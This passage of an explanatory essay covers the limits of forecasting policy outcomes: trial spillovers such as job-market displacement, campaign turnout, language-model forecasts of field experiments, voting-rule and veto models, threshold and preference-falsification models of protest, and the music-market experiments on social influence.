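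An effective nudge may also never become policy. Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, reports on a 2024 study by DellaVigna, Kim and Linos that followed nudges after their trials ended. The adoption rate was 25% for nudges with negative estimated effects, 25% for those with positive but insignificant effects, and 30% for those with positive and significant effects. Correctly forecasting that a nudge would work would therefore have helped little in predicting whether the government would adopt it. Forecasting the effect's size might have helped more, since adoption rose from 17% in the bottom third of effect sizes to 38% in the top third, but that difference was not statistically significant.

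The government trials were large, but each compared people who got a nudge with people who didn't, so they could not show what happens when an intervention changes conditions for everyone.

### The no-interference assumption

A standard trial assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call this no interference, and it is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Without interference, the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without the intervention. If treated people take something from untreated people, the untreated group does worse than it would have with no program, and the comparison overstates the program's benefit.

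Let *T*(*p*) be the average outcome of treated people when a share *p* of the population gets the intervention, and *U*(*p*) the average outcome of untreated people at the same share. A trial measures *T*(*p*) − *U*(*p*). A policy for everyone moves the population from *U*(0), where nobody is treated, to *T*(1), where everybody is. Its effect is

*T*(1) − *U*(0) = [*T*(*p*) − *U*(*p*)] + [*U*(*p*) − *U*(0)] + [*T*(1) − *T*(*p*)]

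The policy's effect is the trial result plus the program's effect on people who are left out, *U*(*p*) − *U*(0), and the change for treated people when everyone else is treated too, *T*(1) − *T*(*p*). Without interference, both added terms are zero and the trial gives the policy's effect. If there is interference, the researcher needs to observe places where nobody is treated and places where everybody is, and an ordinary trial has neither.

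Suppose a city in the invented state has 1,000 people looking for an apartment and 500 vacancies, so half of them find one. A housing agency coaches a random 500 of them on their applications, which makes each of them 1.5 times as likely to get an apartment as someone without coaching. Of the coached applicants, 300 (60%) find an apartment, compared with 200 (40%) of the others. The trial shows a benefit of 20 percentage points. But the city still has only 500 apartments, so the 50 extra apartments that went to the coached group were lost by the other group. If the agency coaches everyone, nobody has an advantage and the success rate returns to 50%. In the formula, the effect of the full policy is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0.

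A smaller trial would not solve the problem. If the agency coaches only 10 of the 1,000 applicants, about 75% of them will find an apartment, compared with just under 50% of the rest. The uncoached applicants lose only about a quarter of a percentage point each, so they are an almost perfect control group. The trial correctly measures a benefit of about 25 percentage points for a few people when hardly anyone else is coached, but the total effect is still zero.

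### Displacement in the French job market

Economists call this kind of loss displacement. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues looked for it in France by randomizing the share of people treated. The program paid private agencies to help people under 30 find work if they had at least two years of higher education and had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. Each participant got a personal caseworker, whom they were supposed to meet every week.

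The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five offer rates: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of eligible job seekers. Then they randomly chose who would be offered the program in each area. This design provides *U*(0) and *T*(1), the two quantities that an ordinary trial lacks.

The main results cover 11,806 people who were not working at the start. After eight months, those offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who had not been offered it. In a conventional trial, that would have been the only comparison, and the program would have looked successful. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas without the program. Compared with people in those areas, those offered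 the program were only 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized evaluations, even the gap within areas was gone after twelve months.

The program's total effect also includes the losses among job seekers who weren't offered it. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that offering the program to half of an area's eligible job seekers would change the average chance of a long-term job among all of them by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 2.1, or about −0.85 points. The estimates are too imprecise to establish a small net loss, but they provide no evidence of a net gain.

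People who enrolled seem to have benefited, by an estimated 3.6 points compared with areas without the program. But only 35% of those offered a place enrolled (43% of those not working), and those who declined were exposed to the same displacement as everyone else. A planner who took the benefit from a trial with high enrollment and scaled it down for lower enrollment would miss the losses from this displacement.

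Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In areas with high unemployment, after the 2008 recession began, people who were not offered the program were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in similar areas without the program. Elsewhere, Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement. This fits a model in which employers do not create enough new jobs to match the extra job searching, especially in a slump.

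The evidence on the overall size of displacement is weaker. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it appears among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. Losses should grow with the share of people offered the program, but they didn't clearly do so. The trial was not well suited to detecting this, because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so offering the program to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by just 9.5 points. Some of the losses may also have fallen on less educated workers, whom the survey did not cover.

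### When small effects add up

Political campaigns provide a more encouraging case. Enos and Fowler (2016), in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, estimated the total effect of the 2012 US presidential campaigns on turnout. They cite a review of more than 200 experiments, which found that a canvasser's visit raised turnout by an average of 1.0 percentage point, a piece of mail by 0.7 and a phone call by 0.4. Nearly all of these experiments compared a single contact with none, but voters in a contested state could get dozens, and nobody knew whether the later contacts would reinforce the earlier ones or just annoy people.

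Nobody can randomize a whole presidential campaign, so Enos and Fowler used television markets that cross state borders. The Boston market, for example, includes parts of Massachusetts and New Hampshire. Residents on both sides of the border saw the same advertisements and news, but the campaigns worked hard to mobilize voters in New Hampshire and made almost no effort in Massachusetts, which Obama was sure to win. Any difference in turnout should therefore mostly come from phone calls, mail and canvassing.

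The campaigns raised turnout by an estimated 7–8 points in the most heavily targeted states, based on turnout records for nearly every eligible voter in the country. Nationwide, they added about 2.6 million voters. The gains were roughly proportional to the campaigns' effort, with no sign of diminishing returns.

Adding up the effects measured in single-contact experiments gives a total of about the right size. In Nevada, the Romney campaign attempted about 5 phone calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and 0.5 door knocks per eligible voter. If each call raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points, each piece of mail by 0.7 and each door knock by 1.0, as in the experiments, turnout would rise by about 3 points. If the Obama campaign did as much, the two together would add about 6. This estimate is on the high side because many attempts reach nobody, but it shows that the large total needs no special explanation.

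Without randomization, people in contested states might vote more for some other reason, such as knowing that the race is close, but three checks make the estimate fairly convincing. Enos and Fowler found little difference between the two sides of the borders in 2010 turnout or in political interest before the campaign. The effects were also largest among the kinds of people the campaigns targeted, at about 11 points for likely strong partisans and about 6 for people in the middle. Before 2000, when campaigns contacted far fewer voters, turnout was essentially the same in contested and uncontested states.

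Turnout can add up in this way because one person's voting doesn't stop another from voting. But the campaigns raised turnout by 11.3 points among the people who looked most Republican and by 10.8 points among those who looked most Democratic, so much of their effect on the winning margin canceled out. A forecast of turnout based on the contact experiments would have done well, while a forecast of Obama's margin based on his own campaign's contacts would have been far too high, even before considering that rivals can adapt.

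### Predicting field trials with language models

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT models on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. They used Claude 3 Opus to extract 1,261 conclusions and to write two false versions of each. If an experiment had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. The researchers then gave GPT a description of the experiment and asked it to choose among the three. They had removed any numerical effects from the conclusions, so GPT had to predict only the direction of an effect, not its size. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 78% of the time.

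Random guessing would score 33%, but this is probably too easy a baseline. Journals favor results that show an effect, so "unrelated" may rarely be the correct answer. Guessing between only the other two options could then score close to 50%.

Accuracy also varied widely across conclusions. The researchers asked each question 20 times, and the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A consistent answer can therefore still be wrong, and asking again won't correct it. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to sensitive topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence for this is weak. For GPT-4o's best setup, their regression on topic and tone explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy and was not statistically significant overall.

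The models may also have recalled published results instead of predicting them. GPT-4o's accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, after its training data ended in October 2023, which is reassuring. But economists often circulate drafts for years before publication, so the training data could still have included the findings. Vivalt used a stricter test, excluding any paper whose findings had appeared in public before the evaluation period. This seems to have been worthwhile, since the models did recall some results from the excluded papers.

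Vivalt's models also had a harder task, since they had to forecast the size of each effect. The most recent, GPT-6 Astra, had a mean squared error of 0.021 (with effects measured in standard deviations), compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its forecasts were close to the right size overall, so the doubling seen with GPT-4 may be less of a problem for newer models asked directly, at least on these trials. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75–83% of the time, and they were wider where the errors were larger. The forecasts are therefore much more useful than GPT-4o's answers, because the width of the range gives users some warning of which ones to distrust.

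Online experiments give mixed results. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses randomized tests from the website Upworthy, which recorded how often people clicked on different headlines for the same story. It cites earlier work in which unadjusted model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect in the Upworthy data. GPT-4 overestimated effects in survey experiments, and halving its predictions would help there but would make an underestimate like this one worse. The paper also cites two 2026 preprints that compared simulated users with past tests of two versions of a page or product. The simulated users matched the direction of the effect 70–80% of the time, while guessing would get about half.

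These studies score models almost entirely against trial results. Of the 39 papers in Vivalt's initial sample, 37 used some form of randomization. The other two studied school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Two papers are far too few to show how well models forecast policies that apply to everyone in a place. A model that predicted a 2.5-point benefit from the French program would have scored perfectly against the usual within-area comparison, even though the program created few jobs, if any.

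### Which results carry over

Whether a trial's result holds when a policy reaches everyone depends mainly on whether the people it helps are competing with others for something in limited supply. Reminders to vote involve no such competition if the goal is turnout, but help with apartment applications does when the number of apartments is fixed. Job counseling is somewhere in between and depends on the state of the economy, so a trial conducted in a boom may be a poor guide to a recession.

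A result is also more credible if the trial delivered the intervention the way the policy would. The nudge-unit estimates do well by this standard, because a government that sent a letter to 10,000 people can send the same letter to a million. A trial that relied on skilled canvassers or caseworkers is a weaker guide, since a larger program has to find many more of them. Sample size matters too, because a large effect from a small published study may mostly reflect publication bias.

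Researchers can capture some spillovers by randomizing whole towns instead of individuals. If coached and uncoached applicants in a town compete only with one another, comparing towns with and without the program gives the total effect. This works less well if people commute between towns, and it cannot capture changes that affect every town at once, such as a new national law or a shift in interest rates.

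The Tenants' Party could reasonably rely on a large trial of reminder letters to predict turnout among its supporters, but not on a trial of the rent cap to predict the effects of capping rents statewide. Capping the rent on a few hundred randomly chosen apartments would show how much their tenants save and whether they stay longer, but not whether a statewide cap would lead landlords to sell their buildings or developers to build fewer new ones. With so few apartments capped, neither group would have much reason to change its plans.

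## Formal models of voting rules, strategy and protest

Better surveys and larger trials would bring forecasters closer to knowing what people want. In the invented state, however, the statewide vote share was not enough to tell who controlled the legislature, because the seats depended on where the votes were. Formal models work out mathematically what happens when people with given preferences act under given rules. They show that more than one outcome can still be possible even when a forecaster knows the true opinions of every voter and legislator and where everyone lives.

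### Votes on three options

The three members of the legislature are choosing between a rent cap, rent vouchers for poorer tenants, and doing nothing. The first member represents tenants. The second has many landlords in the district and likes the cap least. The third mainly wants low taxes and so prefers the cap to the vouchers, because the cap costs the government little.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
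|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' member | Cap | Vouchers | Nothing |
| Landlords' member | Vouchers | Nothing | Cap |
| Low-tax member | Nothing | Cap | Vouchers |

The cap beats vouchers by two votes to one, vouchers beat doing nothing by two to one, and doing nothing beats the cap by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the legislature picks, a majority would prefer one of the others.

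If members vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. If the chair first puts the cap against vouchers, the cap wins and then loses to doing nothing. If the chair starts with vouchers against doing nothing, vouchers win and then lose to the cap. A chair who wants vouchers can get them by leaving them until the last vote.

So far, each member has voted for the better option in each round. Under the first agenda, however, the tenants' member can see that a vote for the cap leads to no action, which is that member's worst outcome. The tenants' member can get vouchers through both rounds by voting for them in the first. A forecaster who knew all the rankings and the agenda could still get the result wrong by not realizing that this member looks ahead.

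Cycles may not be common. If each of the three members is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. A cycle requires each option to be some member's last choice. If no member ranked vouchers last, one option would beat both others, and the order of the votes wouldn't matter.

### Veto players

A veto player is a person or institution that can block a change in the law. Suppose the policy is now the largest yearly rent increase the law allows. Most voters and the legislature want a limit of 2%, the governor wants 8%, and each side prefers limits closer to its own ideal. The legislature proposes a bill, and the governor signs or vetoes it.

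If the current limit is 10%, the governor will sign anything between 6% and 10%, so the legislature proposes a limit just above 6% and gets it. If the current limit is 14%, the governor will sign anything between 2% and 14%, so the legislature gets almost exactly what it wants. If the current limit is 5%, the legislature wants to lower it and the governor wants to raise it, so nothing passes. The same opinions therefore lead to a limit of about 6%, 2% or 5%, depending on the law already in force.

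Opinion can also change without changing the law. If voters and the legislature came to want 4% instead of 2%, the limit would stay at 5%. A simulated sample that correctly predicted this change in opinion would not help predict the law.

### How often state policy matches majority opinion

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) tested how far opinion determines policy in American states. They used national surveys to estimate support in each state for 39 policies, on subjects including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. Policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, which is roughly what chance would produce for a yes-or-no policy.

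But they also found that states with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that ten states have 40, 45, 51, 53, 56, 58, 60, 62, 70 and 75% support for a policy, and that a state adopts it only when support passes 65%. Opinion then determines policy, yet policy matches the majority in only four states (the two where most people oppose it and the two where support is at least 70%). A forecaster who assumed majority rule would be right about four states, while one who had learned the 65% rule from past cases would be right about all ten. The low match rate is therefore evidence against assuming that policy follows majority opinion, but not against using polls in a forecast.

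*Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy* compared policy with public opinion on 10 issues in all 50 states and found that they matched 59% of the time, 9 points better than random policymaking. Matches were about 17 to 19 percent more frequent in states where citizens could put laws to a popular vote themselves. One would expect this if both rules and opinion affect policy, though these states may differ from the others in other ways too. All these percentages probably depend on the choice of issues, since settled questions would give a higher match rate than disputed ones. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and health care, confirmed the gap with newer data. It also cites Lax and Phillips's finding that policy matches opinion more often on salient issues (those that get the most public attention).

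Individual legislators' votes match public opinion more often than laws do. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority of the public 66% of the time. Veto players can help explain the difference. Suppose that two chambers and a governor each side with public opinion 66% of the time, independently, and that a new law needs all three. A change that most people want then passes about 29% of the time (0.66³). A change that most people oppose fails about 96% of the time, because all three would have to go against the public for it to pass. Under these assumptions, opinion polls would be much more reliable for predicting that an unpopular change will fail than that a popular one will pass.

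### Voting by expectation

Elections can have several possible outcomes even under a simple rule. Suppose a district has 100 voters and the party with the most votes wins. The first choice of 31 voters is the Tenants' Party, 29 voters prefer the Greens, and 40 prefer a rival party. Everyone who supports the Tenants' Party or the Greens ranks the rival last.

If everyone votes for their favorite, the rival wins with 40 votes. If the Greens' supporters think that only the Tenants' Party can beat the rival, they may vote for it instead, and it wins 60–40. Voting for someone other than one's favorite to get a better result is called strategic voting. The Tenants' Party's supporters could instead decide that the Greens are the stronger challenger, in which case the Greens win 60–40.

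Each candidate can therefore win without any voter's preferences changing. A Green supporter who switches alone achieves nothing, since the Tenants' Party needs at least 10 switchers to get 41 votes. Each Green supporter's best vote depends on how many of the others will switch, and the others face the same problem. An endorsement or the memory of the last election could settle what they expect each other to do.

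An ordinary poll of voting intentions gives only part of the information needed here. In a large district with the same shares, sampling error alone would put the Greens ahead of the Tenants' Party in about one in five polls of 1,000 people. Even a perfect poll of first choices would omit people's second choices and their beliefs about who can win.

### A rival who can reply

A rival's reply can reverse the ranking of two messages, as it did with the leaflets earlier. A payoff table can show when the rival will reply. Suppose the Tenants' Party can send voters either an attack on its rival's record or a promise to cap rents. Each cell below gives the party's gain in percentage points, then the rival's payoff. The rival loses whatever the party gains, and replying lowers its payoff by 1 further point because the money could have won votes elsewhere.

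| Tenants' Party sends | Rival stays silent | Rival replies |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4, −4 | 1, −2 |
| Promise | 2, −2 | 2, −3 |

A survey experiment would measure a gain of 4 points from the attack and 2 from the promise. But the rival does better by answering the attack, which limits its loss to 2 points instead of 4, and by ignoring the promise, because a reply would cost money and change nothing. If the Tenants' Party moves first and foresees this, it will send the promise and gain 2 points instead of the 1 it would gain from the attack.

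The conclusion depends on how much the rival loses by replying as much as on the voters. If the rival lost 4 points instead of 1 by replying, it would do better to ignore an attack, and the Tenants' Party should attack after all. An experiment on voters could not distinguish the two cases, because voters react identically in both.

If both parties have to print their last leaflets without seeing the other's, then for any fixed pair of choices, one party could do better by switching. The only stable arrangement is for the Tenants' Party to attack one time in three and for the rival to print a reply two times in three, since neither can then do better by changing how often it does so. A forecaster who knew all the payoffs could reasonably give the attack a probability of one third, but couldn't predict whether it would happen this time.

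Researchers can solve part of this problem by showing some respondents a message together with a plausible reply, which would measure the second column of the table. They would still need a source other than a voter survey for the rival's budget and intentions.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a more general form of this problem, now known as the Lucas critique. People's decisions depend partly on the policy in force and on what they expect from it. If the policy changes, their decisions can change, and so can the statistical relationships economists estimated from their earlier behavior. Lucas argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is therefore no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy.

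The classic example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose the true relationship, in percentages, is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people have expected 2% inflation for many years, the records will fit a simpler equation, unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. This equation may forecast well as long as expectations stay at 2%. A government that trusted the equation would conclude that holding inflation at 6% would keep unemployment at 4%. That would work at first. But once people came to expect 6% inflation, unemployment would return to 6%, and the government would have higher inflation without lower unemployment.

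In the earlier advertising example, the observer misread the effect of advertising, which stayed the same. Here the relationship itself changes, though the observer may have read the records correctly.

The rent cap could cause a similar change. Some landlords leave a good tenant's rent alone for years because they know they can catch up later. Under a 5% cap they would lose that option, so they might raise the rent by the full 5% every year. If landlords in the invented state had been raising rents by an average of 3% a year, a forecaster might overlook this and conclude that the cap would make little difference. A language model that had learned how landlords behave from text written before the cap could make the same mistake.

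The critique implies that old relationships can change under a new policy, but it doesn't establish by how much. A small policy change that few people notice may leave them nearly intact. Forecasts are more reliable if forecasters have records from several places with different policies, or if they know enough about people's burdens and expectations to work out how they would respond to a new policy.

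### Thresholds in a crowd

Protests depend even more heavily on what people expect of one another, because joining a large protest is much safer than joining a small one. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. His examples also include voting, since people may not want to waste a vote on a candidate with little support.

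Suppose there are 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one person breaking a window, because everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. No survey would detect this difference, partly because few people could say whether they would join one rioter or wait for a second.

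To work out the result for any crowd, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people with a threshold of *x* or less, and let *r*(*t*) be the share rioting at step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about 6 people out of 100 riot. If it is just over 12.2, nearly everyone does. The average is the same in both crowds, so a survey report that gave only average willingness to protest would not distinguish them.

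Chance can also decide which people are present. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody who will start a riot. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so they end with a single rioter. Almost nothing happens in over half of the crowds, while others drawn from the same population may produce a large riot. A forecaster who knew every threshold in the city could calculate these probabilities, but would need to know who came to predict the outcome on a particular evening.

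Who knows whom may also matter. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100, which is not enough for the person to join. But 20 people in the crowd are the person's friends, 15 of them rioting, and the person gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The weighted share of rioters is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

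### Hidden opposition

Rioters in Granovetter's model know what they want and can see what others are doing, but under a repressive government people also hide what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why revolutions surprise so many people. In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending to believe something they don't. They disregard their own influence on the outcome because it is negligible.

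A simple version shows how little private opinion may reveal about whether people will protest. Suppose that everyone in a country privately opposes the government. Publicly joining either side gives a person 10 points multiplied by that side's share of public support. A person who hides their opposition loses between 0 and 8 points of self-respect, and people are spread evenly over that range. If nobody protests, loyalty brings 10 points and protest brings none, so even a person who would lose 8 points by pretending stays loyal. That person would protest if they expected at least 10% of others to do so, since at 10% loyalty brings 9 points and protest brings 1, a difference of 8. A person who loses nothing by pretending would wait for 50%.

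If people expect 15% of the population to protest, only 12.5% will join. Seeing this, about half of them will drop out, and soon nobody will be protesting. If people expect 20%, turnout will rise to 25%, then 37.5%, 69% and finally 100%. The tipping point is an expected turnout of one sixth of the population. Everyone is privately opposed throughout, but public opposition can settle at either 0 or 100%.

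In Kuran's model, rising private discontent can make a revolution easier to trigger by lowering the tipping point, but it can't start one by itself. Something must also change what people expect others to do, or what they stand to gain or lose by speaking out. A minor event could trigger a revolution in one country but not in another that looks equally calm.

Some revolutions have surprised both their leaders and outside observers. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see the revolution in Russia. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

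Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to the fall of the East European communist governments. People who despised these governments had kept quiet in public, which made the governments look much stronger than they were, even to the opposition. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition grew explosively.

Some evidence of hidden opinion existed before 1989. Kuran's notes cite a 1983 article on how people in five East European countries would vote if they could. The Czechoslovak government also polled its citizens, although its bulletin of results carried a warning not to show them even to friends. A careful reader could have learned from such information that the governments were unpopular, but not that revolutions would come in 1989, because it didn't include people's expectations of one another.

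In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran remarks that if people had their preferences written on their foreheads, we would have no trouble seeing a revolution coming. This is true if everyone can read the foreheads, because concealment would be pointless and each person would know how many allies they had. But if the forecaster alone could read them, two outcomes would still be possible, as in the example above, where everyone in the country privately opposes the government.

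Kuran's theory is also difficult to test, since anyone can say after an unexpected revolution that people must have been hiding their views. Kuran predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world, but further surprises would fit many other theories as well. A better test would measure private opinions, public behavior and expectations beforehand, in countries that later had revolutions and in countries that did not.

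### When outcomes are easier to predict than opinions

The same models also describe situations in which outcomes are unusually predictable. In the veto example, the 5% rent limit stayed in place even though what voters and the legislature wanted had changed, so a forecaster could have predicted the law correctly without any opinion data. In the three-party district, if everyone expects the Greens to come third, the party may keep coming third even when its popularity changes a lot.

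Many sets of thresholds are also stable, and the example that makes prediction look hopeless is one of the least stable cases in the paper. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 8, fewer than one person in 100 riots. The forecast hardly changes if the true average is 20 and a survey has overestimated it by 5 points. Granovetter also found that friendships made little difference to the crowd that stopped at one rioter, which rarely got past 5 to 10. In the crowd where all 100 people had rioted, friendships usually reduced the riot to a single person.

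Real people are also less mechanical than Granovetter's rioters. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them act a little unpredictably. With *L* percent of the crowd active and a threshold of *T* percent, a person takes part with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where a smaller *m* means more randomness. With *m* = 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. One might expect this to make the crowd's behavior even harder to predict, but it had the opposite effect, and most of the unpredictability disappeared.

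The crowd with the missing threshold of 1 shows why. When one person is rioting, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining in the next round, and people with somewhat higher thresholds have smaller chances. On average, about four people take part in that round, compared with one under strict thresholds, so the riot can get past a gap that would otherwise have stopped it. The effect was stronger in larger groups, which suggests that a rough idea of the distribution of thresholds in a large crowd could be more useful than Granovetter's example implies.

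This result comes from simulated people and depends on their errors being independent. If a rumor makes everyone more cautious on the same evening, the errors won't fill the gaps between people's thresholds. Randomness also made some crowds riot that would never have started under strict thresholds, so a crowd with no instigator may still riot. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

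### Data for the models

An opinion survey supplies some of what each model needs, but never all of it.

| Model | Data needed besides first preferences |
|---|---|
| Condorcet cycle | Legislators' full rankings, the order of votes, and whether members look ahead |
| Veto players | The current law, who can propose a change, and what each veto player would accept |
| Strategic voting | Second choices, and which candidates voters expect to be in contention |
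| Rival's reply | The effect of a message after a reply, and the rival's costs and options |
| Lucas critique | Behavior under different policies, or how people's decisions depend on what they expect |
| Thresholds | The distribution of thresholds, who is present, and who influences whom |
| Preference falsification | Private and public views, the costs of speaking out, and how much opposition people expect |

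Legislative rules and current laws are public, and a pollster can ask for second choices, but thresholds are much harder to get because they describe what a person would do in a situation that may never have arisen. Granovetter suggests inferring them from the order in which people acted in the past, so that the tenth person in a village to adopt a new practice gets a threshold of nine. Researchers could then look for traits that predict thresholds and use them to estimate thresholds in villages where the practice is new.

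Granovetter describes a test of this approach by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 of the villages and predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than standard methods when personal traits explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, and many of those predictions were nearly perfect. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test covers only five villages and some of the traits could not have been measured before the period Dozier was predicting.

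Researchers can at least survey people about their expectations. The sociologist Opp criticizes the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's formal model of the East German protests for its unrealistic assumptions and lack of data. Opp thinks surveys from 1990 suggest that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, a forecaster who assumed that they judged their chances accurately would have underestimated how many would march. But the respondents were surveyed after the revolution had succeeded, which may have affected what they remembered.

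West German pollsters had asked about expectations for decades. Figures published by the German Historical Institute show that in 1983, 7% of respondents thought German unity would definitely or probably come in the foreseeable future, and 60% thought it would not. In 1989, 23% expected it, 33% did not and 44% were unsure. The surveys were useful because they showed a large change in the right direction, even though most respondents still didn't expect the unification that was about to happen. However, the size of a march in East Germany depended on what East Germans expected one another to do, and the West German question didn't measure East Germans' views or their willingness to join.

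## Experiments and simulations with interacting participants

Threshold models show that two nearly identical crowds could behave very differently, but not how often real groups do. To measure that, researchers need several groups that start from the same point. History doesn't provide them, because each event happens only once, but experiments can create them. Simulations in which language models play the participants could add thousands more, provided that the models respond to one another as people do.

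### Parallel music markets

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created such groups with a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with teenagers. They could listen to as many songs as they liked, rate them and download them. The researchers randomly put a fifth of the participants in an independent condition, which showed only band and song names. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", which also showed how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. About 700 people entered each world, and about 1,400 the independent condition.

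In the first run of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds listed them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity easy to see. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the current most popular song with the grid and almost a 50% chance with the sorted list. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was about 7% with the grid and 5% with the list.

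Seeing other people's choices made the songs' success more unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. It was 0.28–0.42 in the worlds with the grid and 0.45–0.56 in those with the sorted list. Downloads were more unequal in all 16 worlds than in the independent condition.

It also made success less predictable. The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's share of downloads in two worlds, averaged over all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the independent participants into two halves 1,000 times and measured the same difference between the halves. In both experiments, the worlds differed more than the halves did. The sorted list raised unpredictability by about 50%, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical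 significance. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

### Ignorance and interaction

A forecast of a group's behavior can fail because the forecaster knows too little about the people in it, or because the same people could have produced several different results. These causes are hard to tell apart when only one result occurs. A record company whose new band fails cannot know whether it misjudged listeners' tastes or was unlucky.

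The music market experiment separates variation caused by differences between participants from variation caused by social influence. Splitting the independent group randomly into halves shows how much results vary just because the participants are different people. The groups in the eight worlds differed no more than those halves did, and the songs were identical, so the extra variation between worlds must come from participants seeing one another's choices. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove the resulting unpredictability.

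A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. In a hypothetical race for the Tenants' Party's nomination, two equally popular candidates start with one endorsement each, and 1,000 local branches then endorse in turn. If every branch tosses a coin, each candidate will end up with close to half, with a typical deviation of 1.6 points. But if each branch picks a candidate with a probability equal to that candidate's current share of endorsements, every final split is equally likely, from a tie to a near-total victory for either. Even a forecaster who knew this rule could not predict the split more precisely in advance. If one candidate has 60% after 100 endorsements, however, a forecast that the final share will also be 60% will typically be off by only about 5 points. Watching the first few choices would therefore help far more than surveying the branches again.

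A forecaster could have learned to predict how dominant the market's winning song would be without being able to predict which song would win. Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-list experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international than the earlier participants. Overall inequality was about the same, but different songs succeeded. One acoustic ballad had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds and came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. In the earlier experiments, changing the display from a grid to a sorted list raised the typical Gini coefficient from about 0.34 to 0.50, but the order of the songs, averaged over worlds, stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.93).

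Downloading a free song is a much less serious decision than voting, and people may hold political loyalties more firmly than opinions of unknown bands. Still, a 2019 experiment by Macy and colleagues found a similar effect with policy issues. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), chance differences in early choices led groups of partisans to take opposite sides of an issue in different runs.

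### Language models as players

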